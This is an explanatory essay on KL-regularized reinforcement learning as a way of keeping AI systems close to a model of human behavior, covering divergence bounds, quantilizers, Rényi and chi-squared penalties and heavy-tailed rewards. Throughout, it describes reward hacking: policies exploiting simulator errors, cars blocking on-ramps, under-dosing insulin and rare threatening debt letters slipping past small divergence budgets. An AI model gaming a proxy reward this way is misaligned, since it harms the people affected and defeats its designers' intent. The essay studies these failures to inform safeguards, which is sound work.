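# Whether staying close to a model of human behavior preserves human values

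## What it means to keep an AI close to a model of human behavior

Engineers build many AI systems in two stages. They first train a model to predict what people would do next, such as which word a writer would put down, which move a player would make, or which way a driver would steer. They then train the same model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The reward is nearly always a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Systems that strongly optimize a proxy often find ways to score well that nobody wanted. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: a simulated humanoid that developed a crazy gait when rewarded for walking, and policies that earned high scores by exploiting errors in the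 simulator.

A common safeguard is to penalize the system for drifting away from the first-stage model while it is trained to maximize the reward. This is called KL regularization, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. It is used mainly with language models, though researchers have also used it to keep game-playing agents (in Minecraft and Diplomacy) and simulated drivers close to human behavior. The safeguard has ordinary engineering uses, but some researchers also hope that a system that stays near human behavior will stay near human values.

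### The people, the imitation and the tuned system

The *demonstrators* are the people whose recorded behavior the system learned to imitate. For a chat model, they include the people who wrote a large body of public text, and often a smaller group who wrote sample answers. The demonstrators had reasons for what they did, but the engineers have only the record of their behavior.

The *imitation policy*, written β, is a model trained on that record to predict what the demonstrators would do next. (A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation.) β is an estimate, and it can be poor where the record has little data. In language-model training, the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses, usually serves as β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes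 this model as having fluency, the habit of following instructions, and a sense of which responses are reasonable. Some recent open models learn at this stage from solutions generated by other models, so their link to human demonstrators is less direct than the word "imitation" suggests.

The *tuned policy*, π, is the system that results from reward training or planning under a penalty for drift. The *anchor* is the policy from which drift is measured, here β.

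A policy π can be close to β, the model of human behavior, without being close to people, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Cohen and colleagues distinguish all three in their formal work as the proposed, base and trusted policies. By "trusted", they assume only that the demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they are admirable in general.

### Measuring the drift

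KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a choice among actions a it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/β(a)],

and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Take a car approaching an amber light, with two options. The imitation policy stops with probability 0.9 and drives through with probability 0.1, because that is roughly what the recorded drivers did. Reward training then produces a tuned policy that does each half the time. The divergence is

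0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(π‖β) by imagining an observer who watches the car without knowing which policy is driving. If it is the tuned policy, KL(π‖β) is the average amount of evidence the observer gains for that conclusion, here about half a nat per light.

The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them changes the sum to 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The difference is modest here but can be infinite. A tuned policy that always stops has a KL(π‖β) of only 0.11 nats, but KL(β‖π) is infinite because the tuned policy never does something that β sometimes does. Suppose there is also a third option, reversing into the car behind, to which β gives probability zero. If π does this even once in a million lights, KL(π‖β) is infinite and KL(β‖π) barely changes. So KL(π‖β), often called the reverse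 direction, penalizes doing what the anchor would not do, while KL(β‖π), the forward direction, penalizes failing to do what the anchor would.

A *mode* is a distinct cluster of behavior within the range that demonstrators show. Textbooks call the forward direction "mode-covering" and the reverse direction "mode-seeking", because in the reverse direction a policy can settle on one mode and ignore the others with little penalty. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Expert drivers avoid a tree by passing left or right with equal probability. A learner that can only represent a single bell curve of steering angles cannot copy both. If it minimizes the forward KL, from experts to learner, it spreads itself across the two modes and the gap between them, and frequently hits the tree. If it minimizes the reverse KL,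 it always goes left or always goes right.

The labels are less reliable than they sound. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the tree example only works if the learner is too inflexible to match the experts. A flexible model can fit several modes under either direction. Once a reward is added to the objective, the number of modes that survive depends mostly on the strength of the penalty, the sizes of the rewards and the anchor's probabilities. Most training uses the reverse direction. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse direction worked better than the forward one for training a small language model on mathematics, probably because the forward direction kept the model's answers more varied than the task rewarded.

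The direction of the KL divergence also matters when β is trained to imitate people. Behavior cloning, the simplest way to train β, amounts to minimizing the forward divergence, KL(demonstrators‖β), as Ke and colleagues show. This penalizes β heavily for missing anything people do but very little for adding things they never do. Putting 1% of β's probability on an act that no demonstrator would commit adds only about 0.01 nats. The tuned policy π can then commit that act 1% of the time without diverging from β at all. More generally, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Cohen and colleagues state that KL(demonstrators‖β) and KL(π‖β) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(π‖demonstrators) is infinite.

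### Penalties, budgets, steps and episodes

Under a *penalty*, the system maximizes

expected reward − λ · KL(π‖β),

where λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. No amount of drift is off limits. With λ at 0.1, a strategy that costs five extra nats is worthwhile whenever it brings in more than half a unit of extra reward. A *divergence budget* works as a cap: the tuned policy may accumulate so many nats over an episode and no more, however much reward lies beyond. For a fixed reward the two are closely related, since tightening the budget has the same effect as raising λ. They come apart when the rewards grow. Double every reward and a fixed penalty holds the system half as firmly, while a budget holds it exactly as before.

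Some training runs combine a penalty weight with a target KL. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason, starts with a penalty weight of 0.001 and adjusts it during training to reach a KL of 0.01. It measures KL from the model's own previous version, not from an imitation of people, but the same mechanism would work with β.

Any figure for drift must also specify how much behavior it covers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is a step. The divergence over a whole episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a model that drifts by only 0.01 nats per token has drifted by 10 nats after a thousand tokens. Those 10 nats could come from a slight change of style throughout, or from one very surprising choice among 999 tokens exactly as β would have written them. Cohen and colleagues limit the total over the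 agent's entire lifetime, in the worst case over everything the agent might observe, which is much stricter than limiting the average per token.

### What the penalized system converges to

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π(a) = β(a) · exp(reward(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In the language-model case, a stands for a complete response. The derivation is short, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out in full. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can bring no gain. That requires reward(a) − λ · ln[π(a)/β(a)] to have the same value for every action, and solving for π gives the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same expression as a prior, β,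 that the reward updates.

Back at the amber light, suppose driving through earns a reward of 1, for the time saved, and stopping earns 0.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of driving through | KL(π‖β) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| no reward training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Here the tuned policy only *reweights* the imitation policy's behaviors, making some more likely and others less, according to their reward. But reweighting can turn a minority's habit into a near-certainty. The more likely behavior switches when the penalty for drifting equals the reward gained, in this case at λ ≈ 0.46. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule that two behaviors are equally likely when λ equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in the logarithms of their probabilities under β. Below that value, the higher-scoring behavior is more likely,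 however rare it was among people, provided that β gave it some probability.

Weights in real language-model training are often far smaller than those in the table. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with λ = 0.001, a common setting, and two answers that are equally likely under β but whose rewards differ by 0.1. In the solution, the higher-reward answer is more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. When two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as under β, whatever the value of λ.

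The formula describes the result of perfect optimization, which no one computes for a large model. Training instead repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the model, and a run that stops early may end much nearer to β than the formula implies. The formula also applies only to the reverse penalty. With a forward penalty, the solution takes a different form, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that it can give probability to high-reward behavior that has zero probability under β.

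### Why engineers add the penalty, and why some leave it out

None of the usual reasons for the penalty concerns human values. Korbak and colleagues argue that without it, a model that maximizes reward should, at the optimum, put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, researchers saw a milder version, with repetitive and less fluent output in translation, summarization, dialogue and code. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list the standard worries as language drift, forgetting of earlier skills, and over-optimization of the reward. In robotics, the appeal was faster learning. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, credit the method with making some physical tasks learnable from fewer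 trials, but they also found that common kinds of imitation policy could make learning slow and unstable.

Over-optimization is the reason most directly related to values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. That model learned from people's comparisons of the early model's responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains the penalty as a way of keeping the policy where the reward model is still accurate. On this account, closeness to β matters because the reward model is accurate there, whether or not β's behavior is good.

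That account also implies that the penalty should be unnecessary when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, because the score does not lose accuracy in the same way as the policy moves. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument, that the penalty may be unnecessary there and may hold the model back. A good deal of recent practice is consistent with this. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) trains with no KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a penalty in its objective but found that the best strength varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could give better results. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses a penalty weight of 0.001. It describes this as leaving the model substantial freedom to move, enough that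 general abilities needed separate testing afterwards. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were KL-regularized to a predictive base, which is now out of date as a description of published training methods.

Dropping the KL term causes problems too. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it leaves the reward open to exploitation when the score comes from a learned model or a language model judge. Their proposed substitute steers training towards regions where small changes matter little. In their experiments it did better than a KL penalty, without tying the model to its starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a standard algorithm collapsed without its KL term when reward arrived only at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. That KL term kept the model close to a recent snapshot of itself, so the result is evidence about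 stability but not about staying human-like.

Even where the penalty appears in the written objective, the software may not apply it. Computing the exact divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that several popular ways of inserting the estimate push the model in a direction other than the intended one. One of them, on average, does not pull the model towards the anchor at all. In their tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the version that follows the intended objective gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. A claim that a system "was trained with a KL penalty" is therefore weak evidence that it stayed close to the anchor. The measured divergence is better evidence, when it is reported.

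A model trained without the penalty still starts from β and may finish near it. Nothing in its objective keeps it there.

### The hope, and three things it could mean

Cohen and colleagues express this hope as an instruction to the machine, "don't do anything I wouldn't do". An earlier, simpler version is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. The argument for the tuned version starts from the fact that people generally don't seize control of the process that pays them, or wreck a building to finish a task early. A good imitation of people therefore gives such acts very low probability. Raising a very low probability a long way incurs a large penalty under KL(π‖β), larger than under measures based only on the absolute size of the change. So the tuned system should learn some skill from the reward without adopting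 the catastrophic strategies. This sacrifices some reward, which proponents accept because the very highest scores may be reachable only by strategies that nobody wants.

Suppose every step holds. It is still unclear what has been preserved, because "human values" can mean at least three things in this argument.

*Exclusion* means that acts no demonstrator would commit stay ruled out. A trainee cashier who learned the job by watching colleagues does not pocket notes from the till, because none of them ever did. The mathematics applies most directly to this sense: in the solution above, an action with β(a) = 0 has π(a) = 0 at any reward. But language models almost never assign a true zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, every token usually keeps some probability, though that of a whole sequence may be astronomically small. In practice, then, the degree of exclusion depends on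 how small β's probabilities are and how strongly the reward favors the excluded acts.

*Intent* means that acts keep the purposes people had for them. A neighbor might ask how your mother is because he wants to know, while a salesman asks the same question in the same tone to keep you at the door. Many demonstrators have asked this question, so both cases satisfy exclusion. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the words, not on why anyone says them.

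*Endorsement* means that people would approve of the acts on reflection. On many roads, most drivers go slightly over the speed limit when passing a school. A car that learned from them does the same, and for the same reason, to arrive sooner. Its behavior and purpose match theirs, yet many of those drivers, if asked later, would say that they ought to slow down. People can also endorse acts that depart from recorded human behavior. A car with better sensors might brake hard for a child whom no human driver could have seen. People would approve, but the penalty would still apply because the recorded drivers in that spot kept going.

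## How much rare or harmful human behavior a small divergence allows

How well the penalty prevents an act depends on how improbable the act is under β and on how much divergence the tuned policy accumulates. The relation between the two is exact, and it shows that the penalty protects less than the phrase "staying close" suggests, because the divergence needed to make an act common grows only with the logarithm of the act's rarity. If one act is a thousand times rarer than another under β, raising it to the same frequency takes at most 6.9 nats more, even if the system then commits it in every episode.

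### The price of a rare act

Suppose that β commits some act with probability p per episode, and that π commits it every time. π diverges least if it otherwise behaves exactly as β does in the episodes where the act occurs. Each of those episodes becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p). That comes to 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand act and 13.8 for one in a million. If π commits the act with probability q instead, the least possible divergence is

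q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

| Probability under β | Cost of raising it to 1% | To 10% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.014 nats | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| one in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| one in a trillion | 0.22 | 2.44 | 27.6 |

A system might learn to write debt collection letters from human examples, one in a million of which threatens violence, and then be rewarded for the sum repaid. It can threaten violence in one letter in ten while diverging from β, the model of the human letters, by only 1.06 nats per letter. A threatening letter gives an observer 11.5 nats of evidence that the rewarded system wrote it, but each of the other letters counts very slightly in favor of β, so the average is still about one nat.

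The same arithmetic applies under a penalty. With λ at 0.1, the optimal policy includes threats in 10% of letters when a threat gets 1.16 units more reward than an ordinary letter. The share rises to half at 1.38 units and 99% at 1.84. If threats had been a thousand times rarer among the human collectors, each threshold would be only 0.69 units higher.

### What a budget rules out

The same formula, read the other way, gives a guarantee. Suppose the whole episode has a divergence budget D. The parts of the formula that involve only q add up to no less than −ln 2, which they reach when q is one half, and the term in ln[1/(1 − p)] is never negative. So q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 can be at most D, and therefore

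q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

This holds for a single act or for a class of acts, where p is the total probability of the class. An event with probability zero under β still has probability zero for any finite budget.

The guarantee is weak for events that are very unlikely but not impossible. With p at one in a trillion and D at 5 nats, the bound is 5.69/27.6, or about 21%, which is close to the true maximum of 19.9%. Five nats is also a small budget, averaging only 0.005 nats per token over a thousand tokens. For the same budget to keep an act below 1% of episodes, β would have to give it a probability of about 10^−220.

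Probabilities that small do occur in language models, but mostly for gibberish. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable under the chat model Llama 2 that using it in 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. About the same divergence would allow a system to always do something that one person in a million does. The penalty therefore protects strongly against gibberish but much less against rare human conduct, because that conduct is written in ordinary sentences that β can predict quite well.

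When the allowed divergence is very small, the bound above is too pessimistic, so the exact formula is better. At D = 0.01 nats, the trillion-to-one act can occur in at most about one episode in 1,900. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of episodes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times. Raising an act's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million adds less than a ten-millionth of a nat of divergence. Engineers estimate divergence from samples, and no realistic sample would reveal a change that small.

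Developers can try to estimate the risk of rare failures from near misses. The method that Schwarzer and Niekum examined scores every test prompt by how close the model came to failing, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the worst risk in all eleven models they tried, though the only risk measured was that a response would begin with an offensive word. They could improve the forecast by training the model further, so the problem is partly treatable, but the result is a reason not to infer the tail of a distribution from its middle.

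All these figures also take β's probability for the act at face value, and β can be wrong about people.

### The other direction protects something else

The guarantee against acts no human has ever done largely disappears under the forward divergence, KL(β‖π). If π behaves like β in 90% of episodes and commits such an act in the other 10%, every human episode is 0.9 times as likely under π as under β, so the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. In general, a limit of D nats on the forward divergence allows behavior outside the human range in up to 1 − e^(−D) of episodes, which is 9.5% at 0.1 nats and 99.3% at 5.

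The forward direction keeps common human behavior from disappearing. Suppose half of the demonstrators add a warning when asked about a risky do-it-yourself repair. If the forward divergence is limited to 0.1 nats, the tuned policy must still warn in at least 29% of cases. The reverse direction allows the policy to drop the warning entirely once the limit reaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Designers therefore have some reason to use the forward penalty if they worry about losing ordinary decent behavior, and a strong reason to use the reverse penalty if they worry about strategies humans would almost never use.

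Some safety work still uses the forward direction to guard against alien strategies. In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record and cannot try things out. They combined a behavior-cloning term, which pulls in the forward direction, with an objective that focuses on the worst outcomes. They argue that the cloning term suppresses actions outside the record. On standard benchmarks, their method improved the average of the worst 10% of outcomes while keeping typical returns competitive on most tasks. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a small forward divergence keeps unseen actions uncommon, in proportion to its size, but does not penalize them heavily enough to rule them out.

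Fukazawa and colleagues also criticize another way of staying close, in which the system samples an action from the imitation policy and then adjusts it by a limited amount. The adjusted action can be one that no demonstrator took. If the sampled steering angle is at the limit of what drivers use on a cliff road, two more degrees may send the car off the cliff. Limiting the adjustment keeps the action within the human range only if the original action was further from the end of that range than the largest adjustment allowed.

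### Improbability and importance

Neither direction of the divergence depends on what an act does. Suppose a model writes a long report in which it makes 1,000 independent choices between two synonyms, such as "begin" and "start". β gives each word a probability of 50%, and the tuned policy picks one of each pair 90% of the time. Each choice adds 0.368 nats to the divergence, for a total of 368. If the report also recommends whether to shut down a chemical plant, training that raises the probability of the reckless recommendation from 1% to 50% adds another 1.6 nats.

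A company that wanted to permit the change of style would need a budget of at least 368 nats. That budget would also let the model *always* do anything to which β gives a probability above 10^−160. A budget tight enough to constrain the recommendation would forbid most changes of style. The total divergence doesn't show whether it came from the style or the recommendation, so its size on its own can't prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

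Designers could penalize divergence more heavily on choices that matter, but they would have to specify those choices in advance. If they could do that reliably, they could also have included this information in the reward. A partial list may still be useful (at a bank, transfers matter more than greetings), but staying close to human behavior was appealing because it needed no such list.

### Capping each act separately

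Part of the problem is that KL is an average, so it can stay small even when one act's probability increases hugely, as long as the act remains fairly uncommon. The *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2015, limits the increase for each act separately. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximizer would make the trades with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer ranks the possible trades by expected profit, keeps the top-ranked trades that together make up a share s of β's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their probabilities under β.

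No act can then become more than 1/s times as likely as it was under β. For any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of,

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/s) × average harm under β.

Expected harm is the sum of each act's harm times its probability, and replacing each probability with its maximum, β(a)/s, proves the bound. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from β. It commits an act that is one-in-a-million under β in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, whereas a policy limited only to the same KL divergence could commit it in 38% of episodes.

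According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, the important part of Taylor's work was the proof that no other rule gives a better guarantee if all the designers know about the true cost is that β's average cost is limited. The guarantee depends on this assumption about β. *When to use quantilization* defends it by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in the reward, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Even when the assumption holds, the bound is relative to β's average cost. If the demonstrators do moderate harm on average, a top-1% quantilizer may do up to a hundred times as much.

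A simple approximation, called best-of-N, is to draw N responses from β and return the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is drawn, so none becomes more than N times as likely. This cap seems to sacrifice little reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most reward that any policy could gain at each level of KL divergence, then compares real methods with that limit on one safety task and one summarization task. Best-of-N came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two of the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short. The drawback is that best-of-N can take a lot of computation, because making something a million times as likely requires generating a million responses for each answer.

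That drawback reflects a deeper limit, which *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes for a quantilizer built on a model of good human behavior. With a single sample, the quantilizer acts like a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Suppose a brilliant solution has probability one in a billion under β and a catastrophe has probability one in a trillion. To produce the brilliant solution reliably, s has to be around one in a billion, and the cap then allows a catastrophe in up to one in a thousand runs. If catastrophes were more common among people than brilliant solutions, no value of s would make the system both useful and safe by this guarantee alone.

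The cap also weakens when the system applies it repeatedly. A trader that quantilizes each day at the top 10% makes a given day's trade at most ten times as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of ten days' trades ten billion times as likely. This may not matter for harms that each day's trade does on its own, but the factor of ten billion applies to a crash that takes ten days of coordinated selling. Quantilizing over whole ten-day plans avoids the compounding, but the agent then has to choose a complete plan in advance.

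### Steeper penalties

Between the KL average and the quantilizer's cap there is a continuous family of measures, the Rényi divergences:

D_α(π‖β) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ π(a)^α · β(a)^(1−α).

The order α sets how heavily the measure weights large increases in probability. As α approaches 1, the measure becomes KL. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/β(a), which a quantilizer caps. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(a)²/β(a) − 1.

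A Rényi budget of D limits the chance of a rare event to

q ≤ (p · e^D)^((α−1)/α).

With a budget of 5 nats, KL allows the trillion-to-one act in up to one episode in five. Rényi divergence of order 2 allows it in at most one in 82,000, and infinite order in at most one in 6.7 billion. The higher orders don't penalize every change more. Picking from β's top 1% gives a divergence of 4.6 nats at every order, because it raises the probability of all the selected acts by the same factor. The divergence increases with the order when a policy raises the probability of a few acts by far more than the rest.

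Chi-squared (χ²) penalties work in a similar way but grow much faster when a rare act becomes common. Going from 10% to 50% at the amber light gives a KL of 0.51 and a χ² of 1.8. Going from one in a million to 10% gives a KL of 1.06, about twice as much, and a χ² of 10,000. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain the difference by writing both measures in terms of the logarithm of the factor by which an act's probability increases. The KL penalty rises linearly with that logarithm, and the χ² penalty rises exponentially. They also trained a language model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the best-tuned KL penalty, the trained model scored 16.81, and with the best-tuned χ² penalty it scored 16.94. The advantage for χ² was small, but its results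 also varied much less between runs.

Steeper penalties still don't reflect how much a choice matters. At order 2, the penalty is 495 nats for the 1,000 synonym choices and 3.2 for the reckless recommendation about the plant. Steeper penalties also bring back the quantilizer's trade-off. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a system that imitates a person filling in a Sudoku grid. The system can solve Sudoku, but not in the way people do. Because it cannot reproduce the person's reasoning, its imitation rarely produces a correct solution, so it will usually fail the puzzle under a high-order penalty. A low-order penalty allows it to succeed, but gives little guarantee that it is solving the puzzle as a human would.

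### When rare acts bring huge rewards

A rare act can still distort training if its reward is large enough. Kwa and colleagues studied proxy rewards that are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of extreme scores falls off more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial losses and city sizes. They proved that, with such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from β is arbitrarily close to zero.

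Suppose the chance that β's reward exceeds t is 1/t², so that its average reward is 2. If π produces a reward above 1,000 in 1% of episodes and otherwise acts like β, its average reward is at least 10 and its divergence from β is 0.08 nats. If π instead produces a reward above a million in one episode out of 100,000, the average is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. It keeps falling as the exploits become rarer and more extreme in this way. If the extreme scores are errors in the proxy, π has a much higher average reward than β but is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law on measures that become targets.

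If the reward is heavy-tailed, the constant Z in the exact solution for the penalized objective is infinite for every value of λ, so no penalty per nat is large enough to produce a well-defined optimum.

With light tails, however, the reward that π can gain within a fixed KL budget is limited, and it shrinks to zero as the budget does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since shown that whenever the penalized objective has a solution, the gain in reward exactly equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the amber-light example with λ = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats, and half their sum is 0.35, which is the rise in the probability of driving through. The same researchers also show that the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the true reward widens as the proxy's error grows or λ falls, and that averaging several reward models narrows it.

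Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit. They add that the errors don't seem to be independent of true quality in practice.

To test whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set of random strings was ambiguous, so the theorem probably does not describe the language-model training of that period. They warn that future sources of reward could still have heavy-tailed errors, and a reward such as profit is a plausible case. Even with heavy tails, ordinary training might never find the policies in the proof, which are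 only one family of high scorers. It might instead let both the reward and the divergence grow, possibly with some real improvement. They think failure is more likely when training holds KL to a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme and offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall back towards β's.

A heavy-tailed proxy can also remove the benefit of using a quantilizer, though the quantilizer's cap on harm still holds. Kwa and colleagues studied a policy that keeps only β's outputs above some reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. If errors in the reward are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to β's, because nearly all the outputs above the threshold have high reward through error rather than quality.

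In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed Rényi penalties as a remedy. They consider rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ). These tails are heavy when θ is below 1, though lighter than in the 1/t² example. For such rewards, they prove that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 puts a finite limit on the gain in proxy reward, and that this limit grows roughly as the budget to the power 1/θ. The optimal policy multiplies β by a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below it, whereas the optimal policy under KL multiplies β by an exponential in the reward. At order 2, doubling the amount by which a response exceeds the threshold doubles its boost, while under KL it would square the boost.

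They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They deliberately made the reward tails heavy by raising a small reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, then used a stronger reward model to judge the results. Under KL, the judge's scores first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under divergences of order 2 to 10, the scores rose and leveled off. A second experiment found much the same contrast when the heavy tails came from a model trained to find token sequences that exploit a reward model to get very high scores.

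These experiments support the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the benefit. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight at every order. Because a higher-order divergence is never smaller than KL, some of the added stability may come from a heavier penalty. The judge was also a model, with weaknesses of its own. The theorem limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but it still allows a disastrous act whose proxy reward is modest.

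### Similar actions, different outcomes

The calculations for an episode treat it as a single choice with a single total. Penalties for systems that act over long periods often average the divergence over steps, and tiny differences at each step can add up to behavior that people almost never show. Suppose an insulin pump chooses between a higher and a lower dose 1,000 times. β picks the lower dose half the time, and the tuned policy picks it 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per dose. But the tuned policy will typically give about 600 low doses, and β would give 600 or more less than once in a billion runs. The total divergence of 20 nats reflects how unlikely this is under β, but the per-dose average makes it easy to miss.

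Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. When a policy gave slightly less insulin than the anchor, its actions stayed close to the anchor's, but the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They therefore propose measuring distance between *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it gets into, or of situations and the actions it takes in them, over the whole run.

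Their traffic simulator shows why this should help. A few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under typical human driving. The policy that maximized average speed had the automated cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so such situations are almost absent from β's occupancy measure.

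The theory behind the proposal assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r, greater than zero, over the situations and actions that β produces. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under β. With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action distributions, from a broad class that includes both KL and χ², can give such a guarantee in every environment. For any penalty of that kind there is some environment where a policy scores better than β on the penalized objective and worse on the true reward.

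They compared the penalties in five settings. One was the language-model test, where each episode is a single response and the two kinds of distance coincide. The other four give these median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Setting | Anchor | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
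| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Penalizing divergence from the anchor in any of these ways avoided the collapse that occurred without a penalty. In the glucose and pandemic settings, the KL penalty on actions also prevented nearly all improvement, while the occupancy penalties allowed large gains in glucose control and modest gains in pandemic policy. In the traffic setting, the KL penalty on actions did almost as well as the occupancy penalties.

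The figures overstate how well each method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each one's penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer cannot see. The theory suggests a strength of σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under β, but r is the proxy's correlation with that same unseen true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same framework, restates this rule. Some versions were also unreliable. When the penalty compared only situations and not actions, KL in the traffic setting had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Only the traffic simulator's anchor was a model of human behavior in the ordinary sense, while the other simulators used some sensible starting policy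 for the task.

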